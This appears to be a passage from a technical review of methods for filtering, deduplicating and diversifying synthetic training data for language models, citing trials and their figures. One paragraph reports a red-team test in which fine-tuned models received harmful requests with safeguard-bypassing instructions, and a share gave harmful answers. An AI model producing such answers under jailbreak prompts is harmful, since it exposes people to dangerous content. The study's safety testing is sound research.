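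Quotas help most when the scorer is biased against the small clusters. If it scored every text in the two smaller clusters one standard deviation too low, picking the best 100 from a single pool would take about 97 from the largest cluster. Selection by quota would not change, because it compares scores only within a cluster. For the same reason, quotas don't correct typicality bias within a cluster, where the scorer can still pick the 59 most conventional texts out of 800. They also don't protect a rare kind of text that shares a cluster with a common one, so the number of clusters matters.

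### What the trials found

There is little direct evidence on synthetic training data. The most detailed trial is in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect claims that a given document doesn't support. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each of 35,554 document-claim pairs. The first filter discarded 14,258 examples with the wrong verdict. The second discarded 4,363 whose explanation didn't raise the probability that the 8-billion-parameter model, before this training, gave to the right verdict.

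Si and colleagues expected the correctness check to keep too many easy examples, so they added a diversity filter. They sorted the pairs into ten clusters with K-medoids, which is similar to k-means but uses a real example as the centre of each cluster. They then tested each candidate by giving it to the model as a demonstration before each of the ten central examples, and kept it if it raised the probability of the right verdict for at least five of them. This removed another 5,004 examples, or 30 per cent of those remaining, and left 11,929.

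The table shows how leaving out a filter affected the finished model. The scores are averages over 12 tasks, and the spread is the standard deviation across those tasks.

| Filters used | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 86.4 | 4.6 |
| No diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| No correctness filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| None | 81.2 | 6.7 |

The diversity filter made performance more even across tasks, raising some scores and lowering others. The score on summaries of media interviews rose from 76.4 to 85.1, while the score on RAGTruth, a test of answers based on retrieved documents, fell from 91.3 to 86.8. The average rose slightly but fairly consistently, from 85.0 without the filter to between 85.6 and 86.1 with 6, 14 or 20 clusters or with either of two other embedding models. The reduction in training set size is unlikely to explain the gain, since smaller sets usually do worse.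 Si and colleagues tested the finished model twice, but that doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

The trial is weaker evidence for protecting rare kinds. It used the clusters to build the test panel, not to set quotas, so examples from a small cluster had no guaranteed place. The filter selects for broad usefulness, so an example that helped with only one of the ten kinds would fail, even if it was the best example of that kind. The suspicion about easy examples also remains untested, because testing it would require comparing the difficulty of the data before and after the correctness filter.

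*SPARQ* comes closest to testing quotas on synthetic training data. Its combined filter for quality and diversity beat random selection, but it relied on skill labels instead of clusters of embeddings.

*STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested deduplication on synthetic questions for evaluating models. A judge first removed weak questions, and then an embedding filter removed those too similar to another question. The study compared random samples of 1,500 synthetic questions with a human-written set. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8.17 out of 10 on the human-written questions, 9.43 on the synthetic ones without deduplication and 9.14 with it. In Italian, the scores were 8.00, 8.91 and 8.86. Deduplication made the synthetic questions slightly harder and closer in difficulty to the human-written set, perhaps because the repeated questions were mostly easy. These results don't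 show whether the same filter would improve training data.

Trials on human-written text suggest that the benefit depends on how repetitive the data are. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual collection of web pages, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens before and after MinHash deduplication. Deduplication improved the models in most languages, but the size of the gain varied widely and had no clear relation to how much text was available in the language. Further pruning doesn't always help. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied SemDeDup to text about manufacturing and then pruned the result again with *D4* (2023), a refinement of the same method. The second round added two processing stages and didn't improve the model.

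### Thresholds

The threshold largely determines how much a semantic filter removes. On LAION, SemDeDup kept 80 per cent of the data with ε = 0.00095, 50 per cent with ε = 0.124 and 20 per cent with ε = 0.26. Papers often give little reason for the value they choose. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) set the threshold by hand to reach a target size, within a range that had worked for Abbas and colleagues. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variants of school mathematics problems, uses a cosine similarity of 0.85, which it justifies as widely recognised. Some of the works it cites date from 2003 and 2011, before current kinds of text embedding existed.

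A threshold of 0.85 can also mean different things in different filters. CuratorKIT's sample configuration uses 0.85 too, but for the overlap of three-character sequences in MinHash. Even among embedding filters, a cosine of 0.85 may indicate a paraphrase in one model and only a shared topic in another. Sordo and colleagues compared several minimum distances and chose 0.3 because higher values shrank the data set without making it much more diverse.

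A better method is to sample pairs at different levels of similarity and check how many are real duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) did this to find training texts that match test questions in meaning. For each question, the researchers reviewed the 100 most similar training texts. Most questions had at least one true match, though such matches were rare in the training data as a whole. The paper also confirms that word-based filters catch little, as a rule that looked for shared strings of 50 characters removed less than 7 per cent of the confirmed matches.

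*CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for web text, uses a weighted vote instead of a fixed threshold for pairs of documents with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. According to the paper, a fixed threshold such as 0.95 removes too many documents near the boundary, and the vote preserves many more useful technical documents. The same approach might help with mathematics or code, where two solutions can have similar embeddings but differ in one important step.

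### Uniform style and worthless clusters

Embeddings mostly group texts by topic. A thousand answers on a thousand topics can share the same opening, headings and closing offer of help, but a topic-based filter will treat them all as different. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments varied the number of topics in synthetic pre-training text, similarly consider k-means a weak measure of diversity because it relies on predefined features, which may not capture the grammatical patterns that model-written texts often share.

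*SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, shows how such a pattern can mislead a model. In synthetic safety data, harmless requests are often phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands, so a model trained on them could learn to recognise commands instead of harm. The developers trained a simple classifier on the words in each text, ignoring their order, and removed the examples it could label with confidence. This reduced the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The method can find repetition that topic embeddings miss, but it needs labelled data. It may also remove plain examples of harm, since a request that names a weapon is easy to classify from its words.

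Quotas have the opposite problem when a cluster contains nothing worth keeping. If the cluster of 50 in the worked example consisted of refusals and broken text, square-root quotas would put 15 of these texts into the training data, and equal quotas would put in 33. *CuraWeb* found clusters of hundreds of thousands of web documents, of which up to 99.96 per cent were duplicates. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 documents has only about 80 that aren't duplicates, but its quota would be based on all 200,000. Removing duplicates before setting quotas and requiring a minimum score for every text would prevent most of this, although the minimum score would bring back some of the scorer's bias against rare kinds of text.

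### Whether to deduplicate before or after scoring

If 30 per cent of the candidates are duplicates, removing them before quality filtering saves 30 per cent of the calls to a judge. This advantage disappears when the diversity filter needs more computation than the quality filter. Si and colleagues ran the correctness check first because their diversity filter needed many model evaluations per example. *FineWeb2* deduplicated first so that each experiment with a quality filter would directly show the performance of the final data set.

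Scoring before deduplication makes it possible to keep the best version of a repeated item. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) did this with video, keeping the highest-resolution copy in each group and removing about 30 per cent of the data. In mathematics and code, the equivalent is to verify solutions before deduplicating them. Suppose only four solutions in a group of ten similar ones are correct. If one is kept at random before verification, it will be wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the verifier will then discard it, leaving no solution from that group.

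Quotas work better after deduplication. If 600 of the 800 texts in the largest cluster are near-copies of others, removing them leaves clusters of 200, 150 and 50. Even proportional quotas for a sample of 100 then keep about 50, 37 and 13 texts, instead of 80, 15 and 5. However, deduplication also removes information about how often each text was copied, which can be useful. *FineWeb2* found that repeating selected documents according to their original number of duplicates improved results, even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all.

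These considerations favour removing exact copies first, then verifying and scoring the rest, then removing semantic duplicates and applying quotas. Scoring should rank the texts and eliminate only the clearly defective ones, because a quota cannot recover texts that have already been removed. For example, ChatGPT's filter reduced Alpaca's 718 coding examples to 85. A quota applied after that filter could have kept at most those 85, whereas one applied to the full scored set could have kept the best 200.

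## Selecting for quality and difference together, and widening what is generated

Deduplication and cluster quotas control diversity in a separate step from quality filtering. Some selection rules instead build the training set one text at a time, giving each candidate a single score based on its quality and how much it differs from the texts already chosen. A tenth goldfish poem with the same rhymes therefore scores lower than the first.

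### Four scoring rules

Suppose a generator has written three poems. A and B are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.20 to each of them. The quality scores are 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.60 for C. A developer who wants two poems and ranks by quality alone keeps A and B. The four rules below also start with A, but they use different methods to choose between B and C.

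Greedy marginal gain works with any measure D of a set's diversity. If S is the set chosen so far, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = quality(c) + w × [D(S with c added) − D(S)]

where w is the weight on diversity. With the Vendi score as D, a single poem scores 1. Adding B raises the Vendi score to 1.12, and adding C raises it to 1.96.

Maximal marginal relevance comes from document search. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, describe it as repeatedly picking candidates that suit the query and differ from earlier picks. For training data, quality can take the place of relevance:

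score(c) = λ × quality(c) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between c and any text in S)

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. It measures how well the chosen texts represent the whole pool:

coverage(S) = sum over every text v in the pool of (highest similarity between v and any text in S)

With A alone, coverage is 1 + 0.95 + 0.20 = 2.15. Adding B raises it by 0.05, and adding C raises it by 0.80. A developer can then take a weighted average of each candidate's coverage gain and its quality.

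A determinantal point process assigns a probability to every possible set. It uses a table L with one row and one column per text:

L(i, j) = quality(i) × quality(j) × similarity(i, j)

P(S) is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that covers S

For two texts, the determinant is the product of their squared qualities and 1 − similarity², so it is close to zero when the texts are nearly the same. The table gives the scores for the second choice under each rule.

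| Rule | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Marginal gain in Vendi score, w = 1 | 0.97 | 1.56 |
| Maximal marginal relevance, λ = 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Facility location and quality, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Determinant | 0.06 | 0.28 |

All four rules choose C, but the result depends on the settings. Maximal marginal relevance would choose B if λ were above 0.75. The determinant has no such weight, and it would choose B only if B were more than three times as good as C.

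The rules also treat outliers differently. Suppose the pool contains 50 more poems, each with a similarity of 0.7 to A, 0.8 to B and 0.2 to C. Adding B now improves coverage by 5.05, while adding C still improves it by 0.80, so facility location chooses B. The other three rules compare candidates only with the chosen texts, so they still choose C. Facility location is therefore less likely to select a strange, worthless text, but it is also less likely to select a good text of a rare kind.

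Once the embeddings exist, the simpler rules need little computation. Choosing 5,000 texts from 50,000 by maximal marginal relevance takes at most 250 million similarity calculations, and facility location in its basic form takes about 1.25 billion. Determinants and Vendi scores take longer because each step involves the whole chosen set. With facility location, greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage, because each added text improves coverage by less as the set grows.

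### Early applications to instruction data

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduced DEITA, which uses two models to rate each example's complexity and quality, multiplies the ratings, and sorts the pool by the result. It then goes down the list and accepts an example only if its cosine similarity to every accepted example is below 0.9.

A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on 6,000 examples chosen this way, followed by DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. It scored 7.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Zephyr, built from the same base model with about 200,000 fine-tuning examples and 60,000 pairs, scored 7.34. On AlpacaEval, the two were almost level, at 90.1 and 90.6 per cent respectively. The comparison shows that a small selected set can be enough, but it doesn't show how much the similarity rule contributed.

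*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested the contribution of diversity more directly. Its method, quality-diversity instruction tuning, greedily adds the example with the highest weighted average of quality and gain in facility-location coverage. Varying the weight showed a trade-off between the quality and the diversity of the selected data. The combined rule improved average performance over selection by quality alone, and more diversity particularly helped on the instructions that models handled worst. The diversity filter in *FaithLens* similarly made performance more even across tasks.

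### Preferring rare answers above a threshold

Those methods choose among examples for many prompts, while *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects for both quality and difference among the answers to a single prompt. The method, DivPO, samples several answers, scores them with a reward model and divides them into a high-reward and a low-reward group. It then makes a preference pair of the most unusual answer in the high group and the least unusual answer in the low group. Training on these pairs uses the ordinary DPO objective.

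Suppose a model is asked eight times for a fictional character's occupation. It writes "teacher" four times with a reward of 0.9, "beekeeper" once with 0.8, "person" twice with 0.2 and "purple" once with 0.1. Pairing the highest reward with the lowest would teach the model to prefer "teacher" to "purple". With a threshold of 0.5, DivPO would instead teach it to prefer "beekeeper" to "person". The small difference in reward between "teacher" and "beekeeper" doesn't matter because both are above the threshold.

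In experiments, DivPO increased the diversity of generated persona attributes by 45.6 per cent and of stories by 74.6 per cent, while win rates stayed similar to those of standard methods. Win rates reflect average quality, so some of the unusual answers could still be weaker.

The rule could also correct itself over repeated rounds. If training made "beekeeper" common, the rule would favour some other occupation in the next batch of answers. The theory of repeated selection shows that selection by a fixed reward doesn't correct itself this way. But DivPO still relies on the reward model to decide which answers pass, so it can't choose a good, unusual answer if typicality bias pushes that answer below the threshold.

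### Scoring the contribution of each new example

In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) used marginal gain while generating data. A function-calling model turns a request such as "How much is Apple stock worth?" into a function name and arguments, such as a stock code. Synthetic requests tend to use the same few companies, cities and currencies.

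In each round of their procedure, a language model proposes several candidates, a filter rejects unrealistic or mismatched ones, and the program scores each candidate by how much it would increase the diversity of the existing set. The language model then uses the scores to rewrite its instructions for the next round. At the end, the program adds the best valid candidates to the set.

For requests, the program used eight measures of wording, grammar and meaning. Their scales differ, so it ranked the candidates on each measure and added up 1/(60 + rank) for each candidate across the measures. With two measures, a candidate ranked fifth on both would score 0.0308 and narrowly beat one ranked first and tenth, which would score 0.0307. This method favours candidates that do fairly well on every measure.

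The data set of 1,793 examples had very varied arguments. In random samples of 20 values for one type of argument, the entropy of the clusters averaged 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 values, which means that each value fell into its own cluster. The figures for two earlier data sets, ToolACE and APIGen, correspond to about 11 and 14 equally common clusters. The procedure had optimised this measure directly, so the result is weak evidence of variety on its own. The lead was smaller on a measure based on file compression, which the procedure had not optimised, at 0.55 against 0.50 and 0.49. The requests also scored higher on three of four language measures that were not used in the selection.

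Greenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on equal numbers of examples from each source. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test none of the sources was built from, the model trained on their data reached 85.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.8 per cent for ToolACE and 77.1 per cent for APIGen. But it was worse at recognising when no function fitted the request, scoring 92.9 per cent compared with 95.4 for ToolACE and 97.5 for APIGen.

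These gains appeared in both model performance and the diversity measures, but the experiment compares whole pipelines, and the new data also included deliberately similar functions that the model had to learn not to call. Isolating the effect of the marginal-gain score would require rerunning the same pipeline with randomly chosen valid candidates. Greenstein and colleagues compared several rounds with a single round, but only on the diversity of 90 requests.

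They also found that diversifying the arguments of every function in a request that needed several produced too many implausible combinations, so they applied the procedure to only one function per request. Computing time also limits how far diversity can be pushed, since scoring a new example takes time at least proportional to the size of the existing set. At about 2,000 examples, scoring one took time comparable to a call to the language model.

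### Random selection from a large pool

Elaborate selection doesn't always beat picking examples at random. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, took two collections of about a million examples each and tested methods that score examples without an outside model. Almost none clearly outperformed random selection. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, varied the source data, the number of examples and the tests, and found that popular methods often failed to beat random selection consistently. Selection could also cost more than fine-tuning on the whole data set.

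Random selection is a strong baseline because it roughly preserves the pool's mix, unlike selection with a biased scorer. Selecting by quality score also helps less when developers have already removed the worst data. Xia and colleagues concluded that diversity mattered more than quality in selection at this scale, so their result is a stronger argument against ranking by quality than against selecting for diversity.

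Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a partial reply in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and confirmed that many methods did worse than random selection. Some got worse when given a larger pool. But one fairly simple method, which compares a model's internal representations of candidates with those of examples from the target task, consistently outperformed the more complex ones.

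This method chooses data for its relevance to a known purpose, so its success doesn't show that rules for diversity work at scale. *SPARQ* offers better evidence in mathematics, where a joint filter for quality and diversity beat random sets of equal size.

### Variety that selection can't recover

Selection methods can only keep answers that the generator wrote. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, therefore distinguishes methods that widen the range of candidates from methods like DivPO that select among them afterwards.

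Raising the temperature often fails as a way to get more varied candidates. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace this to two problems in the probabilities that models assign to possible next tokens. First, models put too much probability on a few valid tokens. When asked for a random city, for example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile". Second, the less probable tokens include both valid and invalid ones, so a higher temperature makes nonsense more likely along with rare good answers.

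Many sampling methods try to avoid nonsense by allowing only tokens that the model ranks above some cut-off. To test how well the best possible cut-off could work, researchers tried different next tokens in unfinished answers, let the model complete each one and had a judge decide whether the result was valid. Even an ideal cut-off either excluded valid tokens or admitted invalid ones, and the problem worsened over the three successive tokens they examined. Larger models did only slightly better.

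Small losses at each step multiply over a long answer. If a cut-off kept 90 per cent of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps, only 12 per cent of valid answers would still be possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that the loss grows exponentially with the number of steps at which valid and invalid tokens are mixed. Their measurements cover only short stretches of text and depend on a judge, so the size of the loss in complete answers is less certain. A developer who wants rare answers may still need a different generator or prompt.

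### Using several source models

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested whether data from several models preserves more variety than data from one. They had models of three size classes answer Dolly's human-written prompts. In each class, one data set came entirely from a Llama 3.1 model and another from four models of different families. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

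The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Output perplexity measures how predictable the fine-tuned model's answers were to the original Llama model. Self-preference is the average score that the model, acting as a judge, gave to Llama's news summaries minus the average it gave to the others.

| Fine-tuning data | Output perplexity | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 |
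| Llama's own answers | 1.26 | 0.193 |
| Four source models | 1.38 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | −0.013 |

Schaffelder and Gatt interpret the higher perplexity as evidence that training on several sources reduces the narrowing of the output. But a Llama model predicts other models' writing less well than its own, so learning their styles would raise perplexity even if the answers were no more varied. Their test on human text is more convincing. The model trained on four sources predicted held-out human answers better than the one trained on Llama's answers, and the larger model showed the same pattern. Mixing sources also helped preserve varied wording but had less effect on variety of meaning.

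In the single-source condition, the model was trained on text generated by its own model family, Llama, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of using four sources from the benefit of using sources other than Llama. A data set generated entirely by Qwen, for example, would help distinguish the two.

The lower self-preference could help a developer who wants the fine-tuned model to judge answers from several generators. But the model trained on human answers gave every source nearly equal scores, which would also happen if it had become worse at telling good summaries from bad ones.

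The safety results depended on the size of the source models. Schaffelder and Gatt gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests with instructions designed to bypass their safeguards, and a judge rated each answer's harmfulness and quality from 1 to 5. About 39 per cent of the 8-billion-parameter models' answers scored at least 4 on both. The version trained on Llama's own answers produced 36 per cent of these high-scoring answers. If all four versions in the table had been equally vulnerable, it would have produced 25 per cent.

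With four source models, the 70-billion-parameter model's share of such answers rose with the size of the sources. With a single source, the share fell as the source grew from small to medium. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting examples of when to refuse, but they did not test this. Adding source models for variety therefore calls for a separate safety test.

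### Choosing which models to combine

Liu, Xu and colleagues studied which models to use for each prompt. They asked 18 open models for 50 answers to each open-ended question. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of all answers that differ in meaning, divided by the highest possible total for 50 answers.

On prompts from real chatbot conversations, the model with the best average score reached 23.8 per cent. Choosing the best model for each prompt, with the results already known, would have raised this to 33.0 per cent. A router trained to predict the best model from the prompt alone reached 26.3 per cent, and splitting the answers between its top two choices gave 26.7 per cent. The router made generation two to three times slower, mostly because it often chose larger models.

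The single model with the best diversity coverage was one of the smallest, with 1 billion parameters. It gave 42.6 different answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0 out of 10. Llama-3.3-70B gave only 16.4 different answers, with an average quality of 4.2. A model can therefore score higher on diversity coverage with many mediocre answers than with a few good ones, so a developer of training data might also set a minimum quality score.

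Liu and colleagues conclude that using more than two models brings no further gain, but that holds when the developer already knows the best models for each prompt. When models were picked at random, coverage kept rising, from 20.9 per cent with one model to 21.9 with two and 24.3 with ten. These figures seem to come from only ten questions, but they suggest that a developer who doesn't know which models suit a task could benefit from using more of them.

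### Memory across batches

A model given the same prompt in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, a program keeps a record by storing embeddings of accepted ideas, and it rejects any new idea whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds 0.85. It also rewrites the prompt for each batch, listing recent ideas, crowded topics and categories with few examples. The prompts rotate among four strategies, such as reversing an assumption or borrowing from another industry. The generator also estimates how likely another model would be to suggest each idea, and the program discards those rated at 10 per cent or more.

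In the main test, GPT-5-mini was asked for 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging in 200 batches. Without memory, an average of 5.6 per cent of the ideas in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50. With the full method, the figure was zero, but it had to be, because the test counted duplicates with the same embeddings and 0.85 threshold that the filter had used to remove them. Deduplication alone also gave zero.

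The effect of the prompts on what the model proposed is better evidence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the filter rejected 30.1 per cent of ideas as duplicates when the prompt stayed the same and 11.0 per cent when the program updated it. With GPT-5-mini, the rate fell only from 5.7 to 5.0 per cent. Updating the prompt also led to more clusters of ideas, with 18 in one run compared with nine for deduplication alone. However, the number of clusters depends on the minimum cluster size. When the minimum was three ideas instead of five, unfiltered generation produced more clusters than the full method.

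The generator is less reliable at estimating how obvious its ideas are. Without an instruction to be unusual, it rated 85 per cent of its ideas at 10 per cent or higher. When the prompt asked for ratings below 10 per cent, it rated nearly all its ideas below that threshold. The ideas may have become more unusual, or the generator may only have reported lower numbers. Among the ideas generated without that instruction, the ratings barely correlated with an idea's distance from the centre of the set.

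The tests on trained models gave mixed results. The researchers trained classifiers to predict each idea's category, holding the number of categories constant. The F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, rose from 17.1 to 19.3 per cent for packaging and from 13.2 to 14.2 per cent for writing prompts. For exam questions, it fell from 83.8 to 12.7 per cent, partly because the strict filter left so few examples.

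The scores are also hard to compare because each classifier was tested on a held-out part of its own data set. If the data were repetitive, near-copies could appear in both the training and test portions. That would inflate the score for unfiltered exam questions, about a third of which were repeats by the end. A common test set written by people would give a fairer comparison.

### Asking for many answers at once

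A prompt can also ask for several answers in one reply, so that the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. *Verbalized Sampling*, which estimated typicality bias in human ratings, proposes asking for several answers together with their probabilities. A model asked for one joke tends to return the most typical one, but asking for a set of jokes with probabilities should produce something closer to the range of jokes it has learned. Zhang and colleagues reported that in creative writing this method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly for one answer.

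Liu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities were necessary. They compared a request for all possible answers with the same request plus probabilities. They did this first in the user's prompt and then, as in the original method, in a system prompt, which gives the model general instructions before the conversation. The table shows diversity coverage for 50 answers. The fixed questions have a complete list of correct answers, such as the days of the week.

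| Questions and model | User prompt: all answers | User prompt: with probabilities | System prompt: all answers | System prompt: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Llama 8B | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Fixed, GPT-4o | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Asking for all answers in the user's prompt did as well as or better than the original form of verbalized sampling in every row. Within the system prompt, adding probabilities helped slightly or made no difference. These results suggest that most of verbalized sampling's gain over direct requests comes from asking for many answers at once. The models in this comparison are from 2024, and newer ones might give more useful probabilities.

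Liu and colleagues found that in long lists, answers became shorter and their average quality fell further down the list. Asking for one answer at a time produced better answers but more repetition. To generate training data, a developer could ask for a list of short ideas and then have the model develop each one separately, although this comparison did not test that approach.

### Costs and gains in trained models

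The table compares the methods by the extra work they require and by the kind of improvement that researchers measured.

| Method | Extra work | Effect on diversity | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEITA | Two scores and an embedding per example | Not isolated | Similar to models trained on far more data |
| Quality-diversity instruction tuning | Quality scores and similarities across the pool | Higher on the measure it optimises | Better than quality alone, especially on the worst-handled instructions |
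| DivPO | Several answers and reward scores per prompt | 46% higher for personas, 75% for stories | Similar win rates |
| Marginal gain for function calls | Several model calls per example, with scoring time that grows with the set | Higher on most measures, including some it did not optimise | 7 to 8 points higher than with two other pipelines |
| Several source models | Access to each model | More varied wording, little change in meaning | Better prediction of human text, mixed safety results |
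| Batch memory | About $0.50 in total per 1,000 candidates | No repeats by its own threshold | Mixed, with different test sets |
| Verbalized sampling | A longer prompt and reply | Higher than single requests, but not than a request for all answers | Not tested in the comparison by Liu and colleagues |

Unlike the other methods, DivPO aimed for variety in the trained model's output, so its diversity gains are themselves performance gains on tasks such as story writing. For methods that build training sets, more diversity is useful only if the next model learns more from the data. Quality-diversity instruction tuning has the most direct evidence of this, because its experiments varied the weight on diversity within one selection method. The larger gain in function calling is less direct evidence, because it came from comparing pipelines that differed in several ways.
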